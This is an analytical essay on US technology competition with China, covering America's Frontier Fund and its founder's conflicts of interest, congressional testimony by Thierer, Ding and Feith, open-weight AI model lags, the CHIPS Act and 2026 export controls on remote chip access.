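America's Frontier Fund is Louie's attempt to put the argument into practice. It began as a non-profit, according to GovCon Wire's *America’s Frontier Fund to Invest in AI, Microelectronics to Secure US Tech Advantage*. It first focused on AI, microelectronics, mobile networks, synthetic biology, advanced manufacturing, new materials and quantum science. All of these except new materials are also on the list that Louie attributes to China and told Americans to "steal".

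On an undated mission page, America's Frontier Fund criticises American venture capital for "too often neglecting foundational technologies with long time horizons". The fund says it will invest at every stage of a company's growth and reinvest its returns in later funds and companies. It also plans to pay for shared platforms that lower the cost of developing a product. Without them, a small chip company might have to buy expensive test equipment it would use for only a few weeks.

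The fund also wants to connect laboratories, universities and start-ups "beyond the five dominant coastal tech cities". According to MITRE's *Jordan Blashek*, the fund's co-founder Blashek also co-founded Roadrunner Venture Studios, which starts companies around new technologies. Roadrunner is based in Albuquerque, New Mexico, far from those five cities.

*How America Can Win the Frontier Technology Renaissance*, a 2023 episode of the podcast The Realignment, presents this as a new playbook for founders, investors and scientists. By then the fund's interests included energy. The fund also offers, in *Build the Future with Us*, to help its companies sell to the government, because "demand is often the greater constraint".

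The fund's promise of "once-in-a-generation returns" from technologies that it says other investors neglect doesn't fit easily with Louie's larger argument. If the returns are that good, a few successful private funds should be enough to bring other investors back to hardware. Ordinary or poor returns would strengthen the case for public money but give private investors less reason to join. Returns could vary, so a useful strategy would have to identify which technologies need public help.

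The fund has sought public help itself. In December 2022 the Pentagon and the Small Business Administration announced a programme of government-guaranteed loans for investment funds. The loans are meant to raise the funds' returns, according to the Office of Strategic Capital's *Investment Fund Financing*. A fund with $100 million from investors might borrow another $100 million. If its investments doubled in value, it could repay the loan and keep nearly $300 million, instead of the $200 million it would have without borrowing. The government carries much of the risk of failure.

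Fortune (2026) reported that, shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the Pentagon published a list of 17 funds it had added to the programme, including America's Frontier Fund. Louie had been advising the outgoing administration, so his public and private work overlapped closely, though this doesn't show that he influenced the choice.

### The conflict of interest

This overlap made the fund representative's February 2023 remarks about profiting from a war in the Pacific awkward. At the time, the fund's chief executive was advising the president, and the fund was leading the Quad Investor Network, a White House-sponsored group of investors from the United States, Australia, India and Japan.

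The Intercept acknowledged that other funds would also profit from such a crisis, but it objected to this one because of its ties to the people who would decide how America responded. The fund did not comment for the article, and no later public reply is easy to find.

Louie had a conflict of interest whether or not he acted on it. An adviser who reads secret intelligence about Taiwan might learn which components were about to become scarce, and a fund that invests in scarce components could profit from knowing. Disclosing his investments and stepping aside from decisions that affected them would have reduced the danger, but the article doesn't report whether Louie did either.

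Louie's financial interests don't affect whether the United States relies too heavily on Taiwan. TSMC's share of chip production is the same whoever invests in its competitors, and the representative's example of one small component holding up a huge industry is the kind of weakness Louie warns about. His conflict of interest matters more when he recommends how to spend public money. His fund reportedly asked lawmakers for $1 billion, and an adviser without a fund might have preferred a tax credit that any manufacturer could claim.

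## Where other analysts disagree with Louie

Adam Thierer, Jeffrey Ding and David Feith have each told Congress how the United States should compete with China in AI, and none would start with a national technology strategy. Thierer would free private companies from regulation, Ding would help ordinary businesses adopt new technology, and Feith would cut China off from advanced chips. None of them appears to have been responding to Louie in their testimony. Ding comes closest, because he criticises the NSCAI report that Louie helped write.

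### Thierer's case for markets

Louie had told Americans to steal China's list of priority technologies, but Thierer (2025) didn't think Washington should start planning as Beijing does. "We won't beat China by copying China," said Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He appeared before a House subcommittee less than three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that rivalled the leading American ones. He admitted that China's progress had stunned him.

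The R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* reports that when a committee member asked whether investment or permissive rules mattered more, Thierer answered that AI needs both, but that permissive rules bring in the investment. A start-up that has to comply with fifty different state laws must pay for lawyers before it has customers, which makes it less attractive to investors. Thierer counted almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals and wanted Congress to override or suspend them. His model was the 1990s, when Congress and the Clinton administration kept internet rules light and American companies went on to dominate the industry.

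DeepSeek supports Thierer's argument better than he shows. A Chinese hedge fund paid for the company, so the model that alarmed Washington didn't come from a company the state had chosen to back. The history of the internet supports him less, because the Pentagon paid for the network that became the internet and bought many of the first microchips. Light rules may explain why American companies made so much money from the internet, but they don't explain why the United States had it first.

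Thierer and Louie still agree on a good deal. Both want talented foreigners to stay in the United States, and Thierer explicitly includes Chinese students. Both want the government to use more AI. Thierer also warned against letting China set global AI standards, which is close to what Louie feared about 5G.

### Ding's case for adoption

Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, asked senators to pay less attention to who invents a technology and more to how it spreads through the economy. A country can publish the best research on machine vision and gain little from it if its factories still inspect parts by eye. Ding, a political scientist, argued that analysts had overrated the Soviet Union because they looked at its science and overlooked how little of it reached ordinary production. He thought they were repeating the mistake with China.

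To test this, he took the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on dozens of measures, and separated the measures of invention from those of diffusion. On invention, China's average rank was 13.8, almost level with America's 11.9. On diffusion, China's average rank was 47.2 and America's was 26.9. He also reported that more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. The NSCAI had supported its warning about China with counts of breakthrough papers and investment in start-ups, which in Ding's view measure the wrong thing.

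Louie would probably accept the principle that using a technology matters more than inventing it, since he told Congress in 2021 that China planned to apply what Americans discovered. The two men disagree about which country is better at using technology.

Ding accepts, though, that the country that pioneers a method "has a first-mover advantage in the widespread adoption of that technique". He also says his argument applies less to supply chains and military power, so most of Louie's worry about Taiwan falls outside it.

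### Feith's case for export controls

Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that computing power would probably decide the contest in AI. Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, had been the National Security Council's senior director for technology. He granted that China has excellent engineers and enormous energy resources. But training large models takes vast numbers of advanced chips, and China has too few.

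Feith cited estimates that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei would make few of its own. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expected Huawei's output in 2026 to equal between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The American figure must mostly count chips that American companies design, because TSMC makes the bulk of them in Taiwan. So the advantage Feith wants to protect depends on the same factories that Louie is afraid of losing.

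Feith proposes closing the gaps in export controls. He cited a median estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, about a third of its total computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. He thought chip-making machines might matter even more, because a machine lets China make its own chips for years. He said American controls on these machines have gaps because Dutch and Japanese suppliers keep selling to China.

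Critics say that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Feith replied that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, so it pursues self-reliance anyway. This is a good answer to the claim that selling China chips would stop it from making them, but it doesn't show that controls have no effect on how fast China builds its industry. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on research. Medin and Louie described the same cycle in network equipment.

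Louie and Feith differ mainly in their priorities. Louie had himself asked Congress for stronger export controls, and Feith does not oppose American factories. Feith backs the Chip EQUIP Act, which would bar taxpayer-supported fabs from using equipment from hostile countries.

### How long a lead in AI lasts

American AI companies have stayed ahead of Chinese ones, but the gap is small and hasn't clearly grown. If first-mover advantage worked in AI as Medin and Louie thought it did in 5G, the American companies should be pulling away by now.

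For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the figure grows by a day for every day without a better release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its launch in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, so the lag has moved up and down without an obvious trend.

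Kimi is also the best open-weight model from any country. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models.

Other measures give a similar lag for general ability and a longer one for cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied the cybersecurity version of that index in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months the institute had measured through most of 2025.

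| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | Best models, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The GLM and DeepSeek models are Chinese. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. These comparisons exclude unreleased models, so the real American lead could be longer.

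Ding told the Senate in 2023 that China was "years, not months" behind in large language models, and DeepSeek-R1 proved him wrong within a year and a half. But that forecast was about the best laboratories, and his main argument is about everyone outside them.

A leader can stay three or four months ahead for years and still have little control if customers can switch to other models. Many seem to have switched. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, reported that Chinese models' share of traffic, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), rose from 1.2 percent in 2024 to more than half by the summer of 2026. The 2024 figure matches one from OpenRouter, a service through which developers rent many different models, so the count probably covers only that service, whose customers are unusually free to switch. Lower prices give them a reason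 to do so. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60 percent of the price.

Batteries are harder to explain by first-mover advantage. Sony, a Japanese company, sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, yet by 2023 China could make 1,705 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year and the United States 93, according to *Welcome to the Arena* (2025), from Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). The early lead passed to a country with an industrial plan, which counts against Louie's theory of how leads work but in favour of his belief in planning.

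SCSP also contradicts Ding. It found that the United States was ahead in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology, but that China was better at turning inventions into products in fields such as biopharmaceuticals.

The evidence on AI adoption is poor. Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 16 percent of working-age Chinese. That gap supports Ding. But China's official internet agency counted 515 million generative AI users in China in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Microsoft starts from data on its own products, which fewer Chinese people use, and the Chinese agency may count anyone who has tried a chatbot once.

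Ding's older measures are out of date as well. He described Chinese firms as slow to adopt industrial robots. But according to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed about 295,000 in 2024, more than eight times the American number. China also has roughly eight times as many factory workers, so the two countries added robots at about the same rate per worker.

A survey asking firms in both countries which tasks they use AI for, how often, and whether output per worker has risen would be the best test of Ding's view. Data on what American and Chinese AI companies earn in third countries would help test Louie's. If the leaders keep their customers there after an equally good and cheaper rival appears, then first-mover advantage exists in AI too.

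### Public money for what investors neglect

In August 2022 Congress did much of what Louie and the NSCAI had asked for. The CHIPS and Science Act offered $39 billion to support chip factories and a tax credit worth 25 percent of a factory's cost, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. Delaney reported in *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears* that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a House committee in September 2023 that America was still making no leading-edge AI chips.

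TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia unveiled the first wafer made there for Blackwell, its leading AI chip at the time. These chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. In July 2025, Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said chips from the Arizona plant cost between 5 and 20 percent more. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had predicted they would cost 50 percent more.

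Intel has been slower. It had planned to open its first Ohio fab in 2025, but that February it delayed completion until 2030. It did start making chips with its most advanced process at a new Arizona factory in 2025. Samsung moved the opening of its Texas plant from 2024 to 2026.

The CHIPS Act has brought leading-edge chip production back to the United States, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, was the first to make leading-edge AI chips there. Intel comes closest to the all-American fab that Louie wanted. The act is not the only reason for TSMC's Arizona plant, which the company announced in 2020, two years before the subsidies became law.

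The share stakes are harder to judge. In August 2025 the government took almost 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with money it had already awarded to the company, so Intel gained little new funding, though it got $5.7 billion sooner than planned. Intel also no longer had to meet the construction milestones attached to the original grants, which is odd for a policy meant to get factories built.

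The Pentagon's deal with MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, is more like Louie's grand bargain. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares, guaranteed a minimum price for the company's metals for ten years and promised to find buyers for everything a new magnet factory makes. The factory was not due to open until 2028. In January 2026 the Commerce Department offered another magnet company, USA Rare Earth, $1.6 billion in funding and loans in return for shares. Neither deal has yet led to much new production.

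Private investors have spent far more, and Louie's complaint that they would back only software was out of date within two years. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta raised their combined capital spending from about $150 billion in 2022 to about $400 billion in 2025, and most of the increase went into data centres and their chips. Thierer pointed to Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of AI infrastructure, as a sign of what private companies could do.

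It wasn't entirely wrong, however, because the money went to chips that already had eager buyers, and TSMC still made most of them in Taiwan. A boom in data centres does little to help a robot maker with a ten-year timeline.

The United States has the same advantage in start-up funding. According to Yap, venture capitalists put more than $380 billion into American AI companies between 2023 and 2026, and barely a tenth as much into Chinese ones. He puts venture investment of all kinds at $267 billion in the United States and $20 billion in China in the first quarter of 2026 alone. These totals are hard to reconcile, since one quarter seems too large a share of three years, and they probably cover different periods, but the gap is huge in both. Yap runs the Asian business of a financing firm, so he has an interest in telling Chinese founders to look for new sources of money.

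His description of Chinese funding also conflicts with Louie's picture of patient planners. He says state-directed funds prefer older start-ups, and early-stage investors are only just recovering from a three-year drought. China's AI companies have come within a few months of the American leaders with a tenth of the venture money. This should worry both Louie and Thierer, because it suggests that a follower can stay close for little money, whoever funds the leader.

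The test for the subsidised fabs is whether their owners keep expanding them after the grants run out, and whether customers will pay the higher price even with no tariff or government order in place. For the neglected fields, researchers could compare companies that narrowly won public support with similar ones that narrowly missed it. If those that missed it found private money anyway, Thierer is right about those fields.

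### Building capacity or denying access

In June 2026 Feith complained that Chinese companies could get around American export controls by renting chips in foreign data centres. Renting gives them most of the benefit of the chips without bringing them into China. Five months later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop this. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments.

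The rule took effect on 19 November. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Labs train their largest models on tens of thousands of chips, so no Chinese company could train a model that large below the limit. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many advanced chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on.

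Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to the unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On Raschka's measure, a lab that starts two months behind and releases every six months falls about eight months behind before its next model. With a year between releases, it would fall about fourteen months behind, unless another Chinese lab filled the gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

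But this prediction is about a complete cut-off and was made a week after the rule began. OpenAI and Anthropic are also slowing Chinese labs, separately from any limits on chips, by making distillation harder. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. One of the sources told The Business Times that the Chinese lab Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of these safeguards. The new rule could then delay it into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes simultaneous pressure from the government and American AI companies.

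Thierer doubts that controls can do more than slow China down. DeepSeek built R1 despite them, and he thinks they may speed up Chinese chip-making. Ding told senators that the United States should keep an "open system of innovation" even if some intellectual property slipped through to China, according to CISO2CISO, a cybersecurity site that republished an account of the hearing. Louie also valued open science but worried more than Ding about theft.

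Export controls work faster than building factories. TSMC needed more than four years to go from announcing its Arizona plant to making chips there, while a licensing rule can affect a Chinese lab within months. But the rule wouldn't help American companies if a war cut off Taiwan's chips, and the lead in computing power that Feith describes would then shrink fast. Only factories outside Taiwan protect against that, so controls can't replace what Louie wants to build.

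The next year should show how much denial can do by itself. Some Chinese labs depend heavily on rented Nvidia chips and others train on Huawei's, but the safeguards against distillation affect them all. If the labs that rent Nvidia chips fall behind those that use Huawei's after the 90 days run out in February 2027, the rule is the likely cause. If both groups slow down together, the American labs' own defences probably had more effect than the rule. If Huawei's output rises much faster than the estimates Feith cited, the controls will have gained less time than he hopes.
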